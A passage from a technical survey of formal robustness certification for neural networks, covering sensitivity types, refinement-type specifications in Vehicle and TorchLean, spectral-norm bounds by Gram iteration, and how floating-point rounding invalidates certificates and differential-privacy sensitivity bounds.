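| Product of the layers, all inputs | 4 |
| Intervals for slopes, all inputs | 3 |
| Intervals for slopes, within 0.2 of (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
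| True constant, all inputs | 2 |

The Jacobian stays the same as long as x₁ − x₂ remains positive, which holds for every L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5. Even when each score is bounded separately, the certified radius can now be any number below 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, instead of 0.25. The radius does not improve under L2, because the product rule already gives a sensitivity of 2.

### Splitting the region

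Intervals become more precise on smaller regions, so an analysis can divide a region into boxes and examine each one. Zhou and colleagues' program, lipDT, computes lower and upper bounds on the gradient's norm for each box. It discards every box whose upper bound is below the largest lower bound found so far, splits the remaining boxes in half along every dimension, and repeats.

One test ran lipDT on a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, over a region of L∞ radius 0.0000001 around a point where both hidden neurons switch on or off. For the first output, lipDT found a Lipschitz constant of 0.3227 after five rounds of splitting. Three other methods, all based on sound theory, returned 0.0411 because of floating-point errors. CLEVER, which estimates the constant from random samples, returned 0.2816.

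The weights that Zhou and colleagues print explain these numbers. Near this point, the gradient's norm is 0.3227 where only the first neuron is active, 0.2816 where only the second is, and 0.0411 where both are. The methods that gave wrong answers missed the region with the steepest slope. A statistical estimate can also be far too high. When Zhou and colleagues tracked a network with 3,000 hidden neurons during training, CLEVER's estimate of the constant was once about 127, while lipDT showed that it was 2.45.

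Splitting doesn't scale to images. Each split of a box with n dimensions creates 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so Zhou and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about ten inputs. They also analysed a small handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs, but only on a region that needed no splitting.

Zhou and colleagues also state that boxes lose no accuracy for ReLU networks in "general position", a condition that almost all networks satisfy. With two inputs and one hidden layer, it means that no two of the lines where neurons switch on or off are parallel, and no three meet in a point. The two-layer network satisfies this condition but seems to be a counterexample. Its lines cross at (0, 0), where the box of slopes for the first score contains (2, 1), which has an L1 norm of 3. The largest L1 norm in the true Clarke gradient there is 2. Splitting doesn't help, because some box always contains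 (0, 0). The upper bound of 3 is still sound, but it never falls to 2.

Later work uses local slopes for larger networks without splitting. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, bound the L2 sensitivity within a ball around a given input. They first work out which slopes each neuron can have in the ball, for example only 1 for a ReLU whose input stays positive. They then combine these ranges by solving small matrix optimisation problems in sequence, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of layers. In their experiments, the bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrank. They note that computing the Jacobian at individual points does not guarantee a bound, because the slope may be larger between them.

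### Bounds that depend on the input

All the bounds so far assign one number to a region. Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Yoshimizu introduced differential logical relations, which instead use a function of an input x and an error δ. The function returns a bound on how far the output can move when the input moves at most δ from x.

For x², moving the input by h changes the output by 2xh + h². The bound is therefore

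d(x, δ) = 2|x|δ + δ².

This is finite at every x, although x² has no finite global sensitivity. The derivative at x gives only the first term, 2|x|δ, which is zero at x = 0 even though the output can change there. Multiplying δ by the largest absolute slope between x − δ and x + δ gives 2|x|δ + 2δ², which is sound but slightly too large.

These bounds compose. If f has the bound d₁ and g has the bound d₂, then g(f(x)) has the bound

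d(x, δ) = d₂(f(x), d₁(x, δ)).

For instance, squaring twice computes x⁴. At x = 1 with δ = 0.1, the first squaring gives an error of 0.21. The second gives 2 · 1 · 0.21 + 0.21² = 0.4641, which is exactly 1.1⁴ − 1.

The original purpose was to compare two different programs. A developer might replace sin x with x, which is faster to compute and almost the same near 0. The difference between the two functions has no upper bound, so an ordinary metric can't justify the replacement. Dal Lago and colleagues, who take the example from unpublished work by Westbrook and Chaudhuri, instead use the distance |sin x − x| + δ, which is small when x and δ are both close to 0. Their rules bound the effect of the replacement by about 0.00033 for a program that applies the function twice to 0.1. A program's sensitivity is its distance from itself, which is δ for the function that returns x unchanged.

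Dal Lago and colleagues prove that every program in a simple typed language has such a bound. The bound is finite for finite errors if each built-in function maps bounded sets to bounded sets. Functions with jumps can meet this condition. `if x > 0 then 1 else 0` has a bound of 1 if a perturbation of size δ can cross the jump, and 0 otherwise. A function that returns 1/x, or 0 when x = 0, fails the condition because it takes arbitrarily large values near 0. Unlike Fuzz, the language doesn't have to count how often a program uses a variable. For example, the bound for x · x already accounts for both uses of x.

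The drawback is that a checker would have to compare functions instead of numbers. For programs that take other programs as inputs, the bounds also take functions as inputs. Dal Lago and colleagues acknowledge that this makes reasoning complex, and suggest looking for simpler approximations of the bounds. Their papers provide a theory of distances but no type checker.

These distances also break some of the rules for metrics, since a function has distance 0 from itself only if it is constant. Dal Lago, Hoshino and Pistone (2026), in *On the Metric Nature of (Differential) Logical Relations*, work out which rules remain. They require the triangle inequality, and that the distance from x to itself is never larger than the distance from x to any other y. The distance from x to y may differ from the distance from y to x. They prove that these weaker rules are enough for bounds to compose in a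 typed language with real numbers and functions as inputs.

### Programs that return gradients

A bound on a function's sensitivity does not bound the sensitivity of its gradient. ReLU has sensitivity 1, but the output of a program that returns its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so that program has no finite sensitivity. In the two-layer network, the gradient of the margin is (2, −2) when x₁ > x₂ and (0, 0) when x₁ < x₂, and an arbitrarily small perturbation across the boundary x₁ = x₂ can switch between them. Clipping, which scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

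A smooth function can also have low sensitivity while its slope has high sensitivity. The function sin(1000x)/1000 has sensitivity 1, but its slope, cos(1000x), has sensitivity 1,000. Moving the input by about 0.003 can change the slope from 1 to −1. A sensitivity type for a network's scores therefore doesn't bound the sensitivity of a program that uses the network's gradients, for example to train the network or to highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction.

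## Can a type state robustness near one input instead of everywhere?

A sensitivity applies to every pair of inputs, but users often want a guarantee about one photograph. A refinement type can express such a guarantee because it can contain conditions on values, and Cordeiro and colleagues suggest reading robustness as a refinement of a network's input and output types. Suppose c is a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten 7, and no pixel may change by more than ε. In illustrative notation, the type is

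`{x : Tensor [28, 28] | ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε}  →  {y : Tensor [10] | y₇ > yᵢ for every i ≠ 7}`

where the bar means "such that". The input type contains c and every image within L∞ distance ε of it. The output type contains only lists of scores in which 7 wins. A network with this type therefore has a stable label at c. If the output condition is ‖y − F(c)‖∞ ≤ δ instead, the type expresses a local score bound.

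The input region can describe a set of situations instead of surrounding an image. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark for neural network verifiers, is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties covers inputs where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict".

### One run or two

A refinement type of this kind describes single runs, so one nearby image with the wrong label refutes it. Refuting a sensitivity bound takes two inputs whose outputs are farther apart than the bound allows, and neither output has to be wrong on its own. A tool for single runs can still check a sensitivity bound if it analyses two copies of the network together, each with its own input.

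Some properties compare two runs but still concern labels. One is confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among the properties that cover all inputs. It allows the label to change near the boundaries between classes, where no useful classifier can keep it constant.

When layers are composed, their sensitivities multiply, so the checker needs only one number per layer. With refinement types, every output that one layer can produce must be a permitted input of the next, so the checker needs a set of possible values for every intermediate tensor. These sets contain information that a sensitivity lacks, such as whether a particular ReLU always receives a positive number. But they apply only near c, so covering 10,000 test images takes a separate type for each image.

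Checking even one type that states robustness near an input is hard. The general problem is NP-complete for simple ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Cordeiro and colleagues consider checking such types efficiently an open challenge, and existing languages pass the numerical problem to a separate verifier.

### A specification in Vehicle

Vehicle, the specification language whose tensor types appeared earlier, works this way. The following code is a shortened version of a specification that Cordeiro and colleagues print, with new names:

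```
type Image = Tensor Rat [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
classifier : Image -> Tensor Rat [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Rat

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

small : Image -> Bool
small p = forall i j . -epsilon <= p ! i ! j <= epsilon

wins : Label -> Image -> Bool
wins k x = forall j . j != k => classifier x ! k > classifier x ! j

robust : Label -> Image -> Bool
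robust k c = forall p . small p and valid (c + p) => wins k (c + p)
```

The symbol `!` looks up an entry of a tensor, and `=>` means "implies". The last line requires class k to have the highest score for every perturbation p that changes no pixel by more than epsilon and leaves all pixels between 0 and 1. The full specification applies this condition to every labelled image in a dataset.

Vehicle's type checker can check this code before anyone has trained the network. It confirms that c and p have the same shape and that k, which has type `Index 10`, refers to one of the ten scores. If the classifier returned only nine scores, the checker would reject the expression `classifier x ! k`. *Vehicle* (2022), an earlier paper, explains that the language treats the network as a black box with a name and a type. The user later supplies the network as an ONNX file, a common exchange format, along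 with the dataset and the value of epsilon.

Vehicle then translates the specification into queries for Marabou. For each image, Marabou searches for a permitted perturbation with which another class scores at least as high as k. If no such perturbation exists, the condition holds for that image. The type checker checks that the specification is well typed, and Marabou proves that the network satisfies it. The robustness condition is not part of the classifier's type, which remains `Image -> Tensor Rat [10]`.

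Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, say that the type system is mainly for the compiler, which uses it to translate specifications for different tools and to report why a tool can't handle a specification. They leave the numerical work to specialised verifiers because these can handle networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified entirely inside a general theorem prover at the time had a few hundred.

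A user can check a counterexample from Marabou by running the network on it and seeing the wrong label. If Marabou reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust it or check its reasoning, which it can write out as a proof for a separate checker. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Another, written in the language of the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

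A verified network property can also support a proof about a larger system. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a simulated car on a road that extends 3 metres to each side of its centre. At each step, the crosswind changes by at most 1, and the sensor misjudges the car's position by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and returns a change of velocity u. The specification requires that

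|u + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25.

This condition on the output also mentions the input, so a refinement type for it would have to be dependent. Marabou checks the condition, and a theorem prover handles the car's motion. From the equations of the model, the car's next distance from the centre is less than

1.25 + 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.

The four terms come from the network, the error in the current reading (which counts twice), the error in the previous reading, and the wind. The car therefore never leaves the road. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues completed this proof in four theorem provers. *Vancomycert* (2026) applies the same method to a drug delivery system and states its conditions in clinical units instead of the rescaled numbers the network receives.

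### VNN-LIB and CAISAR

Most verifiers read VNN-LIB, the format used in their annual competition. It has no explicit types, and its variables can't be tensors, so each pixel and each score is a separate variable. The specification for one image takes about two thousand lines. The user also has to write the negation of the robustness condition, which is that some nearby image is classified differently.

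Cordeiro and colleagues reported in 2025 that VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. A specification could refer to only one network, so comparing two runs required additional tools.

CAISAR, a verification platform, provides a typed language that compiles to VNN-LIB, so it can use many verifiers and combine them on one problem. Like Vehicle, it can load datasets and refer to several networks. Its types don't contain tensor sizes, however, so its version of the robustness specification needs a separate condition that the perturbed image has as many entries as the original. In Vehicle, a size mismatch would be a type error, but Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers.

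### Running the program on intervals

Some verifiers use interval propagation, which runs the network once with an interval in place of each number, instead of searching for counterexamples. The tensor shapes stay the same, so the same typed program can describe both the ordinary computation and the interval one if the basic operations are reinterpreted to work on intervals.

Each output of a linear layer is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lowest and the inputs with negative weights are at their highest. It is highest when these are reversed. For ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the interval gives the output's bounds.

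The two-layer network from earlier shows the method in full. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, ReLU follows, and the second layer takes the sum and difference of the results. At x = (1.5, 0.5), the scores are 3 and 1. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the hidden values lie in [1.6, 2.4] and [0.6, 1.4], as in the calculation of slopes, and ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged. The second layer then gives the scores:

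- The first score lies in [1.6 + 0.6, 2.4 + 1.4] = [2.2, 3.8].
- The second score lies in [1.6 − 1.4, 2.4 − 0.6] = [0.2, 1.8].

The first score is always at least 2.2 and the second at most 1.8, so the label can't change. But at radius 0.3, the scores lie in [1.8, 4.2] and [−0.2, 2.2]. These intervals overlap, so the method can't verify the label, although the true robustness radius is 0.5.

The intervals don't capture the fact that both scores depend on the first hidden value. At radius 0.3, the first score reaches 1.8 only if that value is 1.4, and the second score reaches 2.2 only if it is 2.6, so no input can produce both. The margin is twice the second hidden value, which is at least 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.8.

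The hidden values also depend on the same two inputs. When both hidden values are positive, the first score is 2x₁. At radius 0.3 it therefore stays in [2.4, 3.6], which is half as wide as the computed interval.

For this input, interval propagation proves robustness only for radii below 0.25, the same limit that the L∞ sensitivities of the separate scores give. The limits match because a linear layer multiplies interval widths by at most its largest absolute row sum, which is also its L∞ sensitivity. Intervals can give tighter bounds when a ReLU receives only negative numbers, because its output interval is then [0, 0], while its sensitivity is still 1.

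Subtracting the scores inside the last layer, as before, raises the limit to 0.5. CROWN, a widely used family of methods, is more general and bounds each value by affine functions of the inputs, meaning weighted sums plus a constant. At radius 0.3, both hidden values are positive, so the bounds on the scores are exactly 2x₁ and 2x₂. The first score is at least 2.4 and the second at most 1.6, which verifies the label.

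If a ReLU's input z can have either sign, the bounds are no longer exact. For z between −1 and 3, for example, the upper bound is the straight line 0.75z + 0.75, which equals ReLU at both ends. The lower bound can be αz for any α from 0 to 1, and α-CROWN searches for the value that gives the tightest final bound.

### One graph in TorchLean

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, put these computations into Lean, where the type of every tensor includes its shape. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, such as `linear` and `relu`. The same graph can run on several kinds of number:

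- real numbers, for mathematical proofs
- floating-point numbers, for running the network
- intervals, for interval propagation
- affine bounds, for methods such as CROWN

Usually, a separate program exports the network to a file, and the verifier may interpret an operation in that file differently from the software that trained the network. A single graph removes this risk for models written in TorchLean. Models from other software still have to be imported.

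To prove interval propagation sound, George and colleagues first prove, for each supported operation, that if its inputs lie in their intervals, its output lies in the computed interval. They then go through the graph in order, so they have already covered an operation's inputs when they reach it. By induction, every value in the graph lies in its interval. They also prove that if the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the label is the same throughout the region.

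TorchLean can also use bounds from faster external programs without trusting them. The program writes a certificate with the bounds for each operation and, for affine methods, the chosen values of α. Lean recomputes each bound from the bounds on that operation's inputs and rejects the certificate if any bound is tighter than the rules justify. Searching for good values of α may take a long time, but checking the result takes only one pass through the graph.

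### Sensitivities in Lean

Lean's types can also express a sensitivity. The following type, in illustrative notation, contains the functions with L2 sensitivity L:

`{f : Tensor s → Tensor t | for all x and x′, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂}`

This is a refinement type too, but it restricts functions instead of inputs, so its condition can compare two runs.

TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.LearningTheory.Robustness.Spec* separately defines global sensitivity, a local score bound and a stable label, each with the norm as a parameter. A user still has to prove that a particular network satisfies these definitions.

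TorchLean's *NN.Proofs.Analysis.Lipschitz* proves some of the necessary facts for real numbers. It shows that ReLU has L2 sensitivity 1 for tensors of any shape and that sensitivities multiply under composition. It also bounds a matrix's sensitivity by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is easier to compute than the spectral norm but can be much larger. For a 100-by-100 identity matrix, the Frobenius norm is 10 and the spectral norm is 1.

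In the two-layer network, each matrix has four entries of size 1, so its Frobenius norm is √4 = 2. The composition lemma then gives the network a sensitivity of 2 · 1 · 2 = 4, twice the value from the spectral norms. With separate bounds on the scores, the certified L2 radius falls from 0.5 to 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25.

The library also proves that a vector's L∞ norm is never larger than its L2 norm, so an L2 bound on the change in the scores also bounds the change in each score. The lemma can't turn an L∞ bound on the input perturbation into an equal L2 bound, because a perturbation that is small in L∞, such as slightly brightening a whole image, can be large in L2.

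These lemmas combine shapes, a norm and sensitivities in one language. However, a programmer has to apply them layer by layer, whereas Fuzz's checker derives a program's sensitivity from its code.

### What TorchLean proves and what it tests

George and colleagues distinguish between theorems that Lean has proved, results that a program written in Lean has checked, and assumptions about other software.

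| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Proved | Interval propagation is sound for supported operations; translation into the graph preserves the meaning of a restricted class of programs |
| Checked for each network | Bounds in a certificate follow from the graph |
| Tested or assumed | Fast code for graphics processors agrees with the definitions in Lean; the import from ONNX is correct |

The verifier was tested on 30 robustness problems for handwritten-digit networks, modeled on those in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. If a method doesn't prove robustness, the problem remains undecided, since the network may still be robust.

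| Method | Problems proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Affine bounds, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Affine bounds in Lean, with imported values of α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External α-CROWN, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External α-CROWN, graphics processor | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external program solved more than twice as many problems as Lean's own methods, but its results count as TorchLean results only after Lean checks the certificates. Importing better values of α made Lean faster but didn't help it solve more problems. George and colleagues expect further progress to require better bounds on the intermediate values or splitting the region into smaller parts.

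The calculations in Lean used its built-in floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, can't verify arithmetic on these numbers, so applying the soundness theorem to these runs requires an assumption about that arithmetic.

In a second test, George and colleagues certified a linear classifier for 8-by-8 images of digits. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 for an L∞ radius of 0.02, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. The classifier's scores all depend on the same 64 inputs, but the checker bounds each score separately, so it may fail to certify some labels that are in fact stable.

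## Where do the numbers in the types come from, and do they survive rounding?

ReLU has sensitivity 1 in every network, but the sensitivity in a linear layer's type depends on the layer's weights, so someone has to calculate it from the trained matrix and recalculate it after any further training. For L1 and L∞, a type checker could do this itself by adding up the absolute values of the matrix's entries. For L2, software can only approximate the spectral norm, and an approximation that is slightly too small makes the type false.

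Rounding is a separate problem because the composition rule and metric preservation assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation.

### Why not compute the exact constant?

The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, so computing the constant directly would give a tighter bound. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions in which no neuron switches on or off. The network is linear within each region, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of any region's Jacobian. This is hard to compute because there can be so many regions. A hidden layer of 100 neurons creates at most 5,051 regions if the network has two inputs, but up to 19 trillion if it has ten.

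Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's exact L2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under a standard assumption, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even a tight estimate for every ReLU network.

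Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the hardness of the exact problem to L1, L∞ and all the norms between them. They also proved, again under a standard assumption, that going through the regions one by one is essentially the fastest possible method. The problem can be easier for restricted networks. For example, the L1 constant can be computed in polynomial time for an input-convex network, whose structure guarantees that it computes a convex function.

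A sensitivity type can use the product of the layers' norms instead, which takes one calculation per layer, not one per region. Scaman and Virmaux generalised this product to other differentiable programs with an algorithm called AutoLip. For each operation, AutoLip multiplies the sensitivity of every input by the largest possible slope in that input, and adds the results. Take the function

ln(1 + exp(x/2)) + |x/2 − w · sin x|

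with a fixed w ≥ 0. The first term has sensitivity 1/2. Inside the absolute value, x/2 contributes 1/2 and the sine contributes w, so the total is 1 + w, which is also the exact constant. Fuzz's rules add up the uses of a variable in the same way. AutoLip differs in that it gets the number for each built-in function from the function's derivative.

### Approaching the spectral norm from the right side

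Scaman and Virmaux compute each layer's spectral norm with classical power iteration. The method starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, scales the result back to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wv‖, the factor by which W stretches the current v.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Power iteration estimates the norm from the factor for one particular vector, so it approaches the norm from below. If the iteration stops early, the resulting sensitivity is too small, and a certifier that relies on it may certify a label that a permitted perturbation can change.

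Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above:

1. Start with A₀ = W.
2. In each round, multiply the transpose of the current matrix by the matrix itself: Aₖ₊₁ = AₖᵀAₖ.
3. After n rounds, take the Frobenius norm of Aₙ (the root of its summed squares), and then take n further square roots.

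Each round squares the spectral norm, and the n square roots undo this. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound after every round. The bound is tight because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others.

The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]] has spectral norm 2. The table compares the two methods. Power iteration starts from v = (0.6, 0.8).

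| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.442 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.924 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.995 | 2.001 |

Power iteration is slow if the two largest singular values are almost equal. In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

TorchLean's lemma uses the Frobenius norm alone, which corresponds to zero rounds of Gram iteration. For the two-layer network, this gave a product of 4 instead of 2. One round lowers the product to 2.83, two rounds to 2.38, and twelve to 2.0003.

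The difference is much larger in deep networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies classifiers with up to twelve hidden layers. The Frobenius norm and the other quick bound, the square root of the product of the L1 and L∞ norms, were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Over all layers, these errors multiplied to a factor of between ten thousand and ten billion, which made the bounds too large to certify anything.

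Convolutions need an extra step because their matrices are huge. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Delattre and colleagues use a Fourier transform to split it into 1,024 blocks of size 64 by 64, run Gram iteration on each block, and take the largest result. The split is exact only if the image wraps around, so that the kernel continues from the right edge to the left. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, so their bound needs a separate argument.

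Gram iteration can also produce too small a bound if its software rounds in the wrong direction. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) avoid this by computing with exact fractions. They shorten the fractions between iterations, measure how much this changes the matrix, and add the change to the bound. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that the code meets its specification. The specification requires that the certifier approve a label only if no L2 perturbation of size ε changes it.

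But exact fractions are slow. Computing the norm of the first layer took tens of hours for a network trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Murray later ran the matrix multiplications in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and added a proven bound on their rounding error. Computing all the norms for the same network then took 19.5 seconds, and the results agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

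### When trusted constants are wrong

Tobler and colleagues verified the code because they found three flaws in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had released with their margin check, although the mathematics behind the check is sound.

One flaw affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last layer. Because ReLU(x/2) equals ReLU(x)/2, these changes cancel and don't change the network's function or its true sensitivity. But the certifier computed a tiny Lipschitz constant and reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, meaning that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified. For 8,682 of the 10,000 images, Tobler and colleagues found a perturbation within that radius that changed the certified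 label.

Another flaw made the certifier approve any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though the slightest change can break a tie. The third flaw came from rounding, which turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights into 0.

Differential privacy software, which uses sensitivities to set the amount of noise, has had similar problems on a larger scale. If every record contributes a number between −1 and 1, for example, adding or removing one record changes the exact sum by at most 1. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found that essentially all the privacy libraries used the sensitivity of the exact sum, although the sums the libraries computed could change by far more.

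Whole numbers can overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to the largest number usually gives the smallest one, so a single record can move the sum across the entire range. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions, cause a less obvious problem. They keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Casacuberta and colleagues constructed a list of about a billion numbers to exploit this:

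1. The first 2²⁹ entries are all 1, so their sum is 2²⁹. From there up, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2⁻²³ apart.
2. The remaining entries form 2²⁸ pairs. Each pair consists of a positive number slightly larger than half this gap and a negative number slightly smaller than half of it.
3. Adding the positive number rounds up to a full gap, while adding the negative one rounds to no change. Each pair therefore raises the total by 2⁻²³, and all of them together raise it by 2²⁸ · 2⁻²³ = 32.

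If one of the 1s is removed, the running total stays just below 2²⁹, where the gaps are half as wide. Both numbers in a pair then move the total by one gap in opposite directions, so they cancel. The two computed sums differ by 33 instead of 1.

Casacuberta and colleagues used such lists to attack libraries from Google, IBM and others. In one experiment, they looked only at the noisy output and tried to identify which of two lists the library had received. They were right in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. Their lists are artificial, but an analyst who is allowed to choose how the software converts each record into a number can produce the same effect with real data. The team discovered the problem while writing proofs for OpenDP, one of the affected libraries. Forte's proofs of its primitives assume exact arithmetic, so they wouldn't have revealed it.

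One of their repairs starts from the triangle inequality. Let S(u) be the exact sum of a list u and S*(u) the sum that the computer returns. Then

|S*(u) − S*(u′)| ≤ |S(u) − S(u′)| + |S*(u) − S(u)| + |S*(u′) − S(u′)|.

The first term on the right is at most the ideal sensitivity. The other two are rounding errors, which numerical analysts have long known how to bound. If each rounding error is at most a, adding 2a to the ideal sensitivity gives a safe bound that accounts for rounding.

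### Why rounding breaks sensitivity

That repair works because two different lists of records always differ by at least one record, so the additional 2a can be included in the sensitivity constant. But a network's inputs can be arbitrarily close together, so no constant of reasonable size covers a fixed rounding error.

For example, x + 1 has sensitivity 1 in exact arithmetic. Most of the networks that Murray studied use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, so the numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) apart. If x is exactly half this gap, the computer rounds x + 1 down to 1. If x is the next larger 32-bit number, the computer rounds the sum up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The two inputs differ by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the outputs by 2⁻²³, which is 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, times as much.

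If x could be any real number, the ratio would have no upper limit, because inputs on either side of the halfway point can be arbitrarily close. This is why Murray says that the floating-point execution of a network is not a Lipschitz function. There are only finitely many 32-bit numbers, so a largest ratio does exist, but a sensitivity of 17 million for adding 1 is too large to be useful to a certifier.

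### Certificates that rounding refutes

A global sensitivity is usually larger than necessary, and the excess might absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this with Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which makes no rounding errors itself but assumes that the network doesn't either. He looked for cases where the certifier approves an input at some radius, but the 32-bit network gives a different label to another input within that radius.

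Murray found such pairs for all three of Tobler and colleagues' image classifiers, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. He also searched around ordinary test images at the radii Tobler and colleagues used, between 0.141 and 0.3. He found no false certificates there for the normally trained 32-bit networks. The rounding errors in these networks happen to be small, but the certifier never checks this.

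Someone who supplies the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network, then adjusted the constants in the output layer to cancel the additions. In exact arithmetic, the scores stay almost the same. The sensitivities don't change at all, because they don't depend on added constants.

With 32-bit numbers, however, the additions lose precision. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a neuron's value is 0.3, adding 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 0.3125. These rounding errors accumulate in the output layer and made the scores about a million times less accurate than before.

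The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates for clothing images and 370 for the photographs in CIFAR-10. The attack may miss some cases, so the true numbers could be higher.

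A sensitivity type based on exact arithmetic would have the same weakness. The original and altered networks would have the same type, and increasing the sensitivity wouldn't help, because the rounding error doesn't shrink with the perturbation.

### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Murray's repair keeps the sensitivity of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m(x) be the exact margin at x, m*(x) the margin that the rounded network produces, and L the sensitivity of the exact margin. Let E be a bound on the difference between the two margins at x, and E′ a bound on this difference at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′,

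m*(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E′ ≥ m(x) − L · ε − E′ ≥ m*(x) − E − L · ε − E′.

We compare the rounded network with the exact one at x′, apply the exact network's sensitivity bound between x′ and x, and then compare the exact network with the rounded one at x. The label is therefore stable if m*(x) > L · ε + E + E′, which is the earlier margin check with E and E′ added.

To find E and E′, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer and keeps two numbers. One is a bound r on the length of the exact layer output. The other is a bound D on how far the rounded output can be from the exact one. For a layer with matrix W followed by ReLU,

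new D ≈ ‖W‖₂ · D + (rounding error of this layer).

The layer multiplies existing errors by at most its sensitivity and adds its own rounding error. This new error is proportional to r because rounding errors are larger for larger numbers, so the certifier needs a range as well as a sensitivity. Before using the formula, the certifier must check that no number in the layer can exceed the largest value the format can represent.

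For the two-layer network at x = (1.5, 0.5), Murray's formulas give E + E′ ≈ 0.0000055 with 32-bit numbers, which lowers the certified L2 radius from 0.707 by only about 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, which have 11 binary digits of precision, the radius falls to about 0.69.

In larger networks, these worst-case bounds add up and can far exceed the actual errors. Murray also offers a tighter check to run before deployment. This check runs the network a second time with 64-bit numbers, measures how far the two runs differ at x, and uses the measured lengths of the layer outputs to tighten r. The result is still sound because the certifier adds a bound on the small errors of the 64-bit run.

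### What the repair costs

Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, which he believes is the only other public verifier that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. ERAN bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier ones, much as CROWN does. The table gives the verified robust accuracy in per cent on five sets of test images, two of which contain handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection. The "Exact" column ignores rounding in the network, and the other columns account for it with 32-bit numbers.

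| Test set | Murray, exact | Murray, rounded | Murray, with measurements | ERAN, exact | ERAN, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

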